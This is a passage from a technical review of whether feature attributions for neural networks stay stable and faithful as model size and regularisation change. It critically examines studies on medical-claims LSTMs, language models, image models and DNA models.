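The retraining experiments described so far kept network size fixed. In 2022, Cheong and colleagues warned that an unnecessarily large model can predict as well as a smaller one but yield worse explanations. They trained models on real medical claims and on synthetic ones, for which they knew which events determined the outcome.

### Patients with known causes

Each synthetic patient is a sequence of up to 30 events drawn from a vocabulary of 45 event types. Ten adverse types, such as myocardial infarction, and ten helper types, such as sleep apnea, raise the risk of a bad outcome. Ten unhelper types, such as diuretics, lower it, and fifteen noise types, such as foot pain, have no effect. Each noise type accounts for about 6% of all events, so roughly 90% of events are noise. The training set has 21,000 patients, and the validation and test sets have 7,000 each.

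In the event-driven dataset the order of events is irrelevant, and the risk depends only on the combination:

| Events in the record, apart from noise | Probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 adverse, 1 helper | 90% |
| 1 adverse, 2 helper | 80% |
| 1 adverse, 1 helper | 70% |
| 1 helper, 1 unhelper | 40% |
| 1 adverse, 2 unhelper | 30% |
| 1 helper, 2 unhelper | 20% |
| 2 unhelper | 10% |

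The recorded outcome is a random draw with this probability, so even a perfect model would get some patients wrong.

In the sequence-driven dataset, recent events count for more. If $\Delta$ is the time since an event, the probability is

$$P=\max\Bigl(0.1,\ \min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_{\text{adverse}}e^{-a\Delta}+\sum_{\text{helper}}e^{-h\Delta}-\sum_{\text{unhelper}}e^{-u\Delta}\Bigr)\Bigr),\qquad 0<a<h<u<1$$

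The effect of adverse events fades most slowly. For example, let $a=0.1$ and $u=0.3$, with three events at one, two and three steps before the prediction. Two adverse events followed by an unhelper event give a probability of 0.82. If the unhelper event comes first, the sum is 1.32, which the formula caps at 1.

The real data are a 5% sample of US Medicare claims from 2009 to 2012, covering about three million people. The task is to predict infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile* from up to 30 days of events. Almost half of the roughly 1,000 events in the vocabulary are risk factors that the team collected from the literature and clinicians, and these serve as the ground truth.

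### Accuracy and overlap

The team compared an LSTM with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another and was given only how often each event occurs. They applied SHAP to both models and also used LRP and attention weights on the LSTM. For a patient with $N$ true drivers, the ground-truth overlap is the share of those drivers that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked events. AUC is another name for AUROC.

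| Data | Model | Test AUC | Overlap, SHAP | Overlap, LRP | Overlap, dot-product attention | Overlap, self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-driven | XGBoost | 0.818 | 0.790 | – | – | – |
| | LSTM | 0.828 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.178 | 0.850 |
| Sequence-driven | XGBoost | 0.832 | 0.723 | – | – | – |
| | LSTM | 0.876 | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.117 | 0.526 |
| Medicare | XGBoost | 0.918 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
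| | LSTM | 0.923 | 0.305 | 0.264 | 0.017 | – |

The overlap figures for the two models are on different scales. XGBoost gets an attribution score for every event in the vocabulary, whether or not the patient had it, and on the synthetic data its ground truth is the full set of 30 informative events. A random ranking of the 45 events would put about two thirds of these in the top 30, so XGBoost's 0.723 is not far above chance. For an LSTM that reads 30 events, three of them drivers, chance is 0.1. On the Medicare data, XGBoost's 0.45 is about the level expected from a random ranking. The LSTM's averages there are low partly because many patients had only one known risk factor, which makes the overlap either 0 or 1.

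If two retrained models have overlaps $o_1$ and $o_2$ with the same true drivers, their top-$N$ lists share at least $o_1+o_2-1$ of their entries, so high overlap also limits instability. Two models with overlaps of 0.993 share at least 98.6% of their entries on average, while two models with overlaps of 0.5 may share none.

### The oversized LSTM

Cheong and colleagues tracked the overlap during training on the sequence-driven data. For XGBoost, it rose to 0.764 at epoch 11 and had fallen to 0.723 by epoch 19, when AUC was highest. They call this a reduction of roughly 5%, but the overlap's margin above the chance level of 0.667 shrank by about 40%. Lower learning rates and more regularisation did not remove the decline.

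The LSTM showed a similar decline in one of the two settings that the paper specifies:

| | "Right-sized" LSTM | "Slightly too large" LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 16 | 16 |
| Embedding length | 8 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Weights in embeddings and LSTM layer | about 1,960 | about 2,830 |
| Overlap late in training | no decline | declines |

The weight counts are calculated from the sizes and exclude the attention and output layers. The team concludes from this comparison that a model of the right size and one that is too large can predict similarly well but have "very different explainability performances".

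The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The larger LSTM has the same hidden size as the smaller one and less than 50% more weights, but its learning rate is more than three times as high, so either change could have caused the decline. The team plots the larger model's overlap over training epochs but gives no final figure beside its AUC, and they computed overlap during training on subsets of 128 to 350 patients. They also report that overlap is highly sensitive to regularisation, but give no LSTM results at different regularisation strengths. Separating the causes would require training both sizes at both learning rates, with several seeds for each combination.

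### Why spare weights might matter

A larger network may have more ways to fit the same data. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) describes underspecification as a particular problem for high-capacity model families. But extra weights don't always add ways to divide the credit. In the earlier example of two tokens that always occur together, suppose each token has an embedding and the model takes a weighted sum of its entries. Whether the embedding has 8 entries or 16, each token contributes a single number, and the two numbers must add up to 2. In a non-linear network, a longer embedding can allow genuinely different solutions, though how many can't be inferred from the number of weights.

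The number of good models may also poorly predict how much their explanations differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares sets of near-optimal models, including image classifiers, by the overlap of their most relevant features. Sets of very different sizes tended to have similarly diverse explanations. Varying the initialisation produced a more restricted set of models, yet their attributions often agreed less. The experiment varied the sources of randomness in training, so it is relevant to the mechanism but doesn't directly test the effect of network size.

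A model might instead use spare capacity to fit noise. Because the outcomes in the synthetic data are partly random, a model can improve its training loss by giving small weights to noise events that coincide with bad outcomes. Suppose a record has 15 different noise events, and each one's spurious contribution to the log-odds is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the weakest true driver contributes 0.1, there is about a 50% chance that at least one noise event outranks it. Together, the 15 contributions typically move a predicted risk of 80% only to between 77% and 83%. Overlap can therefore fall substantially before AUC does.

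The XGBoost results fit this explanation, since the model's AUC on the sequence-driven data fell from 0.897 in training to 0.832 in testing. The LSTM in the results table had no such drop (0.862 in training and 0.876 in testing).

A third possibility is that neurons in larger models add up more terms that cancel. Such cancellation made LRP scores unstable in the example of the nearly balanced gate. If a neuron adds up $n$ independent, normally distributed contributions with mean zero and equal spread, their absolute values add up to about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times the typical size of the net sum. Each neuron adds up 24 inputs in the smaller LSTM and 32 in the larger one, so this ratio rises only from 3.9 to 4.5, which is a weak explanation for a large drop in overlap. In a transformer layer with 1,024 inputs the ratio would be about 26, although trained weights are not random and the relevance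 that reaches a neuron often shrinks along with its sum. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), which studies images, also traces scattered gradient maps to the structure of the network.

Cheong and colleagues did not test these mechanisms separately. One could check the second directly with their data by measuring how much relevance the oversized LSTM gives to noise events.

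### Language models from one family and from several

Early work on text often cited model size as the reason transformers were hard to explain. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) attributed transformers' less faithful explanations to a "highly parameterized architecture". *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) found that attributions pointed in the wrong direction more often on transformers than on simpler attention models, and suggested the number of stacked layers as a possible cause. Both papers compared different architectures, so size was not the only difference.

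Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, compared five fine-tuned transformers on film reviews (IMDb) and tweets. The models ranged from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million weights, to a DeBERTa model with a reported 1.5 billion. Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset, and the researchers measured how well each attribution method agreed with these rankings. The researchers also edited the texts and recorded the average change in the attribution scores. The table shows the results for film reviews.

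| | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts, LIME | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Agreement with experts, SHAP | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Agreement with experts, LRP | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Change after edits, SHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Change after edits, LRP | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

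As the models get larger, agreement with the experts rises for SHAP and falls for LRP. In larger models, the scores of both methods also change more after edits. But this measure of change, like the Euclidean distance, also rises if a larger model has larger scores overall.

Most steps from one model to the next change more than size. TinyBERT was trained to imitate a larger BERT, XLM-R is multilingual, and DeBERTa handles word positions differently. Only BERT-base and BERT-large belong to one family, and even they differ in both depth and width. Between these two, SHAP's agreement with the experts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 on reviews and from 0.57 to 0.60 on tweets, while LRP's fell on both. SHAP's change after edits tripled on reviews but rose only from 0.030 to 0.037 on tweets. These changes go in the same direction as in the full table, but the effect of size is much less certain than it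 appears from the five columns.

Mersha and colleagues also trained models of the same architecture with different seeds, as a test of stability requires. However, the "consistency" they report is a rank correlation between two distances, one between the models' attention weights and one between their attributions. It is high if the attributions differ most on the texts where attention differs most. If every attribution distance were ten times as large, the correlation would be the same. The rise in SHAP's consistency from 0.90 to 0.98 on film reviews therefore doesn't show that larger models have more stable attributions, which would have to be judged from the attribution distances themselves.

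Other comparisons within model families give mixed results. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (2020) compared base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and found that people's explanations matched the behaviour of the large versions less well. This contrasts with SHAP's better agreement with experts on large models.

Smaller models do not always give more stable attributions. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), DistilBERT had a stability score of 0.008 on film-review sentences, compared with 0.110 for the larger BERT. Yet paraphrasing the sentences lowered both scores by about 15%, so the gap may reflect the scale of the measure more than how the models react to a change in wording.

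Newer architectures make the effect of size even harder to isolate. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares BERT with ModernBERT, which is larger, uses rotary position embeddings and was trained on more diverse text. Any of these differences could change how much importance an attribution method assigns to a word's position.

### Depth in image models

Image models allow a cleaner test of depth, because researchers can train a family of them from scratch under the same settings. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, did this for four ResNets with 18 to 101 layers and three DenseNets, and added two pre-trained vision transformers of different sizes. They used two chest X-ray datasets and one of pet photographs, all with masks showing the location of the infection or the animal. Using five attribution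 methods and two measures of overlap with the masks, they ran 90 tests of the effect of model size.

The largest model was best in 11 tests, smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and 48 showed no significant difference. Most effects were negligible to small. These results don't support the idea that deeper networks have better explanations, but they also give little support to the opposite idea, since about half of the tests found no significant difference.

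A separate test of pre-training compared a ResNet and a DenseNet trained from scratch with pre-trained versions of the same networks. Of 60 tests, 15 favoured the pre-trained model, 15 favoured the model trained from scratch or were ties, and 30 showed no difference. One of the pre-trained networks failed to converge on two of the datasets, which weakens the evidence from this comparison.

The masks also limit what the study can show. On the X-rays of collapsed lungs, most models reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.87, but only 1–3% of their top-ranked pixels fell inside the marked area. That area covers 1.4% of an average image, so this is close to chance. The overlap score can't distinguish between poor attributions and models that use evidence outside the mask. It also doesn't measure whether two seeds highlight the same pixels.

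### Models with billions of weights

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) reports that explanations flipped less often in larger language models when the input was edited. The flip rate was 15.0% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 8.3% for one with 70 billion. For Qwen, it was 14.7% at 7 billion and 11.9% at 14 billion. These rates measure stability under edits, not retraining, and a model whose explanations are stable under edits can still rely on different words once it is retrained.

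Faithfulness shows no such trend. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema et al., 2025) tested ten attribution methods on six language models, which completed factual statements in one task and continued biographies in the other. The study randomly masked parts of each token's embedding, in proportion to the token's attribution score, and measured the effect on the output. The figures below are logarithms of the ratio between a method's faithfulness and that of a random attribution, so 0 means no better than chance.

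| Smaller to larger model | Integrated gradients, facts | Integrated gradients, biographies | Occlusion, facts | Occlusion, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 0.22 → 0.52 | 2.42 → 0.70 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 5.11 → 3.89 |
| Gemma 2, 2 to 9 billion | 0.20 → 1.04 | 1.19 → 4.11 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 2.72 → 4.93 |
| Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion | 0.54 → 0.38 | 1.58 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.78 | 2.00 → 3.39 |

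For integrated gradients, the larger Qwen2 model does better on facts and worse on biographies, the larger Gemma does better on both, and the larger Llama does worse on both. For each model, the fact task included only the statements that model completed correctly, so the smaller and larger models may have been tested on different examples.

Studies of still larger models focus more on how attribution methods rank than on the effect of size. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found much the same pattern among methods on a 70-billion-weight Llama model as on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. *ICE* (2026) tested models ranging from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Attributions did worse than random in 18 of its 56 English tests that deleted words. Most of these failures involved gradients, which gave the highest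 scores to function words at the start of the sentence.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.80 between a model's published accuracy and the quality of its attributions. But it covers only three models, each from a different company, and with three points a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 40% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness was 11.9 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. This result is easy to misread because the explanations are texts that the models write about themselves, not scores computed from the network.

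None of these results shows whether two training runs of a very large model would produce the same attributions, partly because repeated training is expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which describes open language models with up to 12 billion weights, puts the cost of training with 25 seeds at about 10 million US dollars. *PolyPythias* (2025) brought the number of seeds to ten at each of five sizes, but only for models with 14 to 410 million weights. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) used half of these seeds to compare the models' predictions at every size. Running an attribution method on the same models would properly test how size affects stability, with the training data and architecture held nearly constant.

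### Choosing the smallest model that keeps its accuracy

Cheong and colleagues advise modellers to keep shrinking the network and increasing regularisation until predictions get noticeably worse, then use the smallest model before that point. They also recommend checking the attributions' overlap with known important features at every epoch. Where the true causes are uncertain, they suggest at least checking whether events known to be noise get low scores. They chose their own right-sized LSTM this way, so its good results don't independently confirm the advice.

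Small models also have a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the three mechanisms. A team can retrain a small network twenty times and measure how much its attributions vary, which usually takes too much compute with a large one. The number of weights that training changes may matter more than the total number. Bogaert's CamemBERT models with frozen layers were as large and as accurate as the fully fine-tuned ones, yet their attributions agreed more.

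The weak point in this advice is the word "noticeably". Suppose a diuretic is dangerous only if a doctor prescribes it after a kidney diagnosis. Of 1,000 test patients, 100 have both the diagnosis and the prescription. The diagnosis came first for 97 of them, and the prescription came first for the other three. A small model checks only whether both events are present, while a larger one also checks their order. The two models disagree about three patients, so their accuracies differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. With a test set of this size, the significance test used for the CamemBERT models would show no significant difference between them, and following the advice would mean choosing the small model.

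The small model's attributions would probably be very stable, because it can use only the crude cue. They would also be faithful, and they would overlap perfectly with the ground truth because both events would rank at the top. But the model would raise a false alarm for the three patients with the reverse order, and the explanation would still look convincing to a doctor.

Larger models can still rely on crude cues. BERT, as fine-tuned in the sentence-pair experiments, tended to ignore who visited whom. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much more likely a language model is to produce a distracting word after the word has appeared in its context. As models in the Pythia family grew from 410 million to 12 billion weights, the effect on the word's score fell from 4.85 to 2.06 when the context was a false statement, but rose from 1.68 to 2.78 when the context was random. Larger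 models were less easily misled by false statements but more affected by meaningless tokens, which is a concern for medical records full of irrelevant events.

Before settling on the smaller model in the kidney example, the team could swap the two events in the records of the 100 patients and see whether the predicted risk changes, which neither accuracy nor attribution tests.

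## Weight decay, dropout and other regularisation

Cheong and colleagues advise modellers to increase regularisation as long as predictions stay accurate. Whether this makes attributions more stable depends on the kind of regularisation, because each kind favours different functions among those that fit the data. Some kinds spread credit over redundant inputs, while others concentrate it on a few.

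### Weight decay and curvature

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, made a theoretical case for weight decay. They wanted to stop people from manipulating an attribution by adding a little noise to an image. Their argument starts from the plain gradient $h(x)=\nabla g(x)$, where $g$ is the output for the predicted class. Between an input $x$ and a nearby input $x'$, the gradient changes at a rate that depends on the matrix $H$ of second derivatives (the Hessian), which measures how sharply the function curves. If the norm of $H$ never exceeds $H^*$ and the path between the inputs has length $\ell$, then

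$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le H^*\,\ell$$

If $H^*$ is 3 and the inputs are 0.1 apart, their gradients differ by at most 0.3.

The weights limit the curvature. Take a network with a single hidden unit, $g(x)=v\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is Softplus, a rounded version of the rectifier:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta z}),\qquad \lVert H\rVert\le |v|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\frac{\beta}{4}$$

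With $v=1$, $\lVert w\rVert=2$ and $\beta=10$, the bound is 10. Halving the weights in both layers reduces it to 1.25. Reducing $\beta$ makes the bend in the activation gentler and lowers the bound further. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a similar bound for fully connected networks of any depth. They also extend the argument to ordinary rectifiers, whose gradient is constant except for jumps at the kinks. The size of these jumps depends on the weights.

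However, the bound limits absolute changes, and smaller weights also make the attributions smaller. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight only multiplies the output by a constant, so the attribution rankings and the correlation between the attributions of any two inputs stay the same. If weight decay raises that correlation, it must have led training to a function that differs by more than scale.

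This seems to have happened in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. They also tested a direct penalty on curvature, which adds $\zeta\lVert H\rVert^2$ to the loss for each training image. Computing $H$ in full would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated its norm from random directions. The last column gives the average correlation between the gradient maps with and without noise.

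| Activation | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Curvature penalty $\zeta$ | Accuracy (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 0 | 0 | 85.8 | 0.32 |
| Rectifier | 0.0005 | 0 | 88.6 | 0.45 |
| Rectifier | 0.005 | 0 | 86.1 | 0.62 |
| Rectifier | 0.01 | 0 | 81.4 | 0.64 |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | 0.0005 | 0 | 86.8 | 0.63 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0 | 0 | 85.6 | 0.34 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0 | 0.000001 | 85.7 | 0.73 |
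| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0 | 0.0001 | 84.1 | 0.90 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and correlation. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 lowered accuracy by almost five points and barely changed the correlation. The curvature penalty more than doubled the correlation without reducing accuracy. The team reports that combining all three techniques helped most, but a network with weight decay of 0.0005, $\beta=10$ and $\zeta=0.000001$ also had a correlation of 0.73. At that setting, weight decay improved accuracy but not stability.

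The combination also raised the correlation for other attribution methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP, which had little room to improve.

These results concern small changes to the input of one trained network, and that kind of stability does not by itself make retrained networks agree. The two linear models in the earlier two-token example, with weights of (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4), have no curvature, so each model's gradient is the same for every input. This is the best result the bound allows, yet the models disagree about the top token. Dombrowski and colleagues trained one network per combination of settings, so they did not measure agreement between seeds.

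Low curvature doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either, because two features with nearly equal scores can still swap places. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore treats weight decay, Softplus and curvature penalties as baselines and proposes training the model to widen the gaps between feature scores. If two scores differ by 0.2, their order can't change as long as each moves by less than 0.1. A wide gap protects the ranking within one model, but a retrained model could have an equally wide gap in the opposite order.

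### A hundred times more weight decay

In *Recognizing protected and anthropogenic patterns in landscapes using interpretable machine learning*, Stomberg, Leonhardt and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on about 19,000 satellite images from Norway, Sweden and Finland to distinguish protected landscapes from those shaped by people. When they raised the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01, the activations in the layer they explained collapsed into a narrow region. The attribution maps changed in intensity, but their basic appearance remained similar.

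The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Stomberg and colleagues give no measure of similarity and do not use ordinary Grad-CAM maps. They first "harmonise" the attributions by averaging them over all training pixels with similar activations, which removes much of what is peculiar to a single image. The maps also looked similar when the team trained on only 191 images, 1% of the data. If such a large cut in training data hardly changes the maps, they are probably too coarse to reveal a moderate effect of weight decay.

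### L1 penalties

An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights, $\lambda\sum|w|$, to the loss. Weight decay shrinks large weights the most, whereas L1 shrinks all weights by the same amount and can reduce small ones to zero. The resulting model uses fewer inputs, so its explanations are shorter.

The difference matters most when inputs are redundant. If B enters the model as 1.1 instead of 1 in the earlier two-token example, a perfect fit requires $w_A+1.1\,w_B=2$. The table shows the perfect fit that minimises each penalty, first for these values and then with A's input slightly larger than B's.

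| Penalty | Contributions of A and B, B slightly stronger | Contributions of A and B, A slightly stronger | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.90 and 1.10 | 1.10 and 0.90 | 0.27 |
| L1 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 2.83 |

The top token changes under both penalties, but L1 gives one token all the credit and drops the other from the explanation. In real data, a new training sample can easily reverse such a small advantage. A doctor would then get an equally clear one-token explanation that names a different token.

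If the two tokens are exactly equal in strength, an L1 penalty does not favour either one, because the weights (2, 0), (1.4, 0.6) and (1, 1) all have the same absolute sum. As long as both weights are positive, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each during gradient descent, so the difference between their starting values remains. Weight decay would shrink that difference. A deep network may have several sparse solutions, and the seed can determine which one training reaches.

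Genetic data have many correlated inputs. In *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 people with 10,000 genetic variants each, ten of which influenced a trait. They trained feed-forward networks, which ignore the order of the variants, with an L1 penalty on the first layer's weights to make the networks select only a few variants. They then ranked the variants by their average absolute DeepLIFT score. Over 25 training runs for each of four simulated population structures, the top ten contained an average of 64–70% of the variants that influenced the trait.

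Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds found different numbers of true variants. Sharma and colleagues call the fit of these networks comparable, although the validation losses were 0.25 and 0.31, which is not a small gap. Their conclusion that analysts need to train and interpret a model with several seeds seems right. But every reported model had an L1 penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty made the selection less stable or whether correlated variants would have caused the same disagreement without it.

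### Dropout

With dropout, a network can't rely on any one unit always being available. In a linear model its effect can be calculated. Return to the two tokens of equal strength, and suppose dropout removes each one independently 20% of the time and scales up the inputs that remain by $1/0.8$. Averaged over the random removals, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac14\Bigl[(w_A+w_B-2)^2+0.25\,(w_A^2+w_B^2)\Bigr]$$

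The second term is smallest when the tokens have equal weights, and the best weights are now 0.89 each. At a learning rate of 0.01, the average difference between the weights falls by 0.125% per step, so 29% of it remains after 1,000 steps and almost none after 10,000. With weight decay of 0.01 instead, 90% would remain after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. Dropout on the inputs could therefore lead models trained from two different seeds to give A and B equal importance.

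The benefit disappears if A and B feed into one hidden unit and dropout removes only that unit, because both tokens are then always removed together. The extra term in the loss depends only on the sum $w_A+w_B$, so it doesn't push the two weights towards each other. LSTMs and transformers may apply dropout to embeddings, hidden layers or both, so the dropout rate alone doesn't determine the effect. Dropout also adds randomness to every training run, which could make retrained models differ more.

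Dropping whole tokens during training may also help explainers such as occlusion and SHAP, which remove tokens from the input. The model has seen many incomplete sequences, so its output on them should be less arbitrary. To find out how much either effect matters in an LSTM or transformer, an experimenter would have to train models with many seeds at each dropout rate and compare their attributions.

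Work on DNA models supports testing regularisation for its effect on explanations as well as on accuracy. *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (Labelson, Tripathy and Koo, 2021) examines gradient maps from networks trained on synthetic regulatory DNA with various regularisation techniques. It concludes that test performance alone is not a good enough reason to choose a model for explanation.

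### Adversarial training and noise

Adversarial training shows the network the most harmful small change to each input, instead of only the input itself:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For a small $\epsilon$, the inner maximum is roughly the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert$. The second term penalises every direction in which a tiny change to the input has a large effect on the loss, including directions unrelated to the real classes.

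Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, with adversarially trained versions of the same networks. They used 1,735 images that all four classified correctly. When they added noise to the images, the adversarially trained networks' gradient maps stayed much closer to the maps for the original images, with an average rank correlation about 36 times as high as for the ordinary networks. This ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is, because the ordinary networks' average must have been below 0.03, given that a correlation can't exceed 1.

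The robust networks were also less sensitive to the explainer's settings. SmoothGrad maps hardly changed when the number of noisy copies rose from 50 to 800. For a method that learns which region to blur, maps made with different random seeds were 1.22 times as consistent for robust networks as for ordinary ones. However, LIME and sliding-patch occlusion showed no consistent gain. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training protects against changes to individual pixels, while these two methods remove whole regions. By the same reasoning, a text model trained to resist small changes in its embeddings might still react erratically when an explainer deletes a word.

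The robust versions were much less accurate than the ordinary ones, with accuracy falling from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50, so the two versions are far from equivalent. The study also compared only one trained copy of each, so it does not show whether robust networks trained with different seeds would give similar attributions.

Smoothing the maps after training takes less compute, but it can mislead by hiding differences between networks. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals on the way back through the network. When Bansal and colleagues applied it to the ordinary ResNet, the average similarity between its maps and the robust ResNet's plain gradients rose from 0.239 to 0.377, although neither network had changed.

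In *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues (2023) report a similar trade-off for models that predict protein function. Adversarial training made gradient attributions match the model's actual sensitivity to input changes, but performance on real data was low. They found that adding independent Gaussian noise to the training inputs was an effective alternative. One plausible reason is that proteins, like DNA and text, consist of discrete symbols, so ordinary training does little to constrain the function between them, while noise provides training examples in that region.

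### Penalising the attributions themselves

One can also compute attributions during training and penalise those that look wrong. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal L(\theta;X,y)+\lambda\,\Omega\bigl(\Phi(\theta,X)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ contains the attributions and $\Omega$, the attribution prior, expresses what they should look like.

The choice of attribution method matters because training may reduce the penalty without changing what the model relies on. For example, if an input is 1 when a token is present and 0 when it is absent, a network's output could be flat near 0, rise steeply between 0.4 and 0.6, and be flat again near 1. The gradient is zero at both values the input can take, so a penalty on the token's gradient would also be zero, even though removing the token would change the output substantially.

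Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use a method that also looks between the real values. Their expected gradients are integrated gradients averaged over baselines $x'$ from the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

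In the example, with the token absent from the baseline, a fifth of the sampled points fall on the steep part of the curve, where the slope is 5. The average slope is therefore 1, and the penalty includes the token's full effect. Integrated gradients normally need 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input, which would make training very slow. Erion and colleagues found that one random pair of $x'$ and $\alpha$ per training step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

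They designed a different penalty for each kind of data. In these penalties, $\bar\phi_i$ is a feature's mean absolute attribution, $W_{ij}$ is the strength of a known link between two genes, and $G$ is the Gini coefficient, which is high when a few features account for most of the total attribution.

| Data | Penalty $\Omega$ | Preferred attributions | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | $\sum\lvert\phi_i-\phi_j\rvert$ over neighbouring pixels | Smooth | More resistant to noise, less accurate |
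| Gene expression | $\sum W_{ij}(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j)^2$ | Similar for related genes | Lower prediction error |
| Patient mortality | $-2G(\bar\phi)$ | Concentrated on few features | Sparser model, more accurate with few training data |

On CIFAR-10, the smoothness penalty reduced accuracy from 0.93 to 0.85. Some of this loss was deliberate, because the team chose the penalty strength that gave the smoothest maps while keeping accuracy within 10% of the original model. The model trained with the penalty was more than twice as accurate as the original on very noisy images. When the team allowed a loss of only 1%, the gain in robustness was modest. They trained five networks per method with different starting weights, but they compared accuracy under noise, not agreement between the maps.

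A smoothness penalty suits data in which neighbouring inputs are related, such as pixels or the samples of a heart signal. In a medical record, a myocardial infarction may appear next to foot pain, and there is no reason for the two to have similar scores. If a model spread relevance evenly over them, its explanation would be smoother but worse.

### A Fourier penalty for DNA

The most direct test of regularisation and retraining comes from Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*. Proteins bind to short DNA patterns called motifs, typically 6 to 20 bases long. Good attributions should therefore form blocks of about that length rather than isolated spikes. The team applies a Fourier transform to the attributions, which splits them into slow and fast waves along the sequence, and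 penalises the fast ones:

$$L=L_c+\lambda\Bigl(1-\sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i\Bigr)$$

Here $L_c$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\hat m_i$ is the share of frequency $i$ in the total. The weight $w_i$ is 1 up to a cutoff that corresponds to the shortest plausible motif, about 6 or 7 bases, and falls gradually above that cutoff. If 70% of the total lies below the cutoff and the rest has a weight of 0.4, the penalty is $1-(0.7+0.12)=0.18$. The penalty depends only on frequencies, so it can be applied without knowing where the motifs are.

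Tseng and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network on four datasets. Binary models predict whether a protein binds to a 1,000-base stretch of DNA (or, for K562 cells, whether the DNA is accessible), and profile models predict the measured signal at every base. They then compared Deep SHAP scores between networks with different starting weights. Their similarity measure is not capped at 1, so only relative changes are easy to interpret.

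| Dataset | Binary models, without → with penalty | Change | Profile models, without → with penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 95.6 → 134.3 | +40% | 332.9 → 405.6 | +22% |
| GATA2 | 105.8 → 140.5 | +33% | 369.1 → 390.5 | +6% |
| Nanog/Oct4/Sox2 | 107.0 → 129.0 | +21% | 216.7 → 246.5 | +14% |
| K562 | 121.1 → 197.5 | +63% | 210.2 → 236.0 | +12% |

Similarity rose with the penalty in all eight cases. The rise was often much larger when the team compared networks trained on 1% of the data with networks trained on all of it. For the SPI1 profile models, for example, similarity in this comparison rose from 77.6 to 233.1. Among the binary models, the best of 30 networks with the penalty was 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the best of 30 without it in each of the four datasets.

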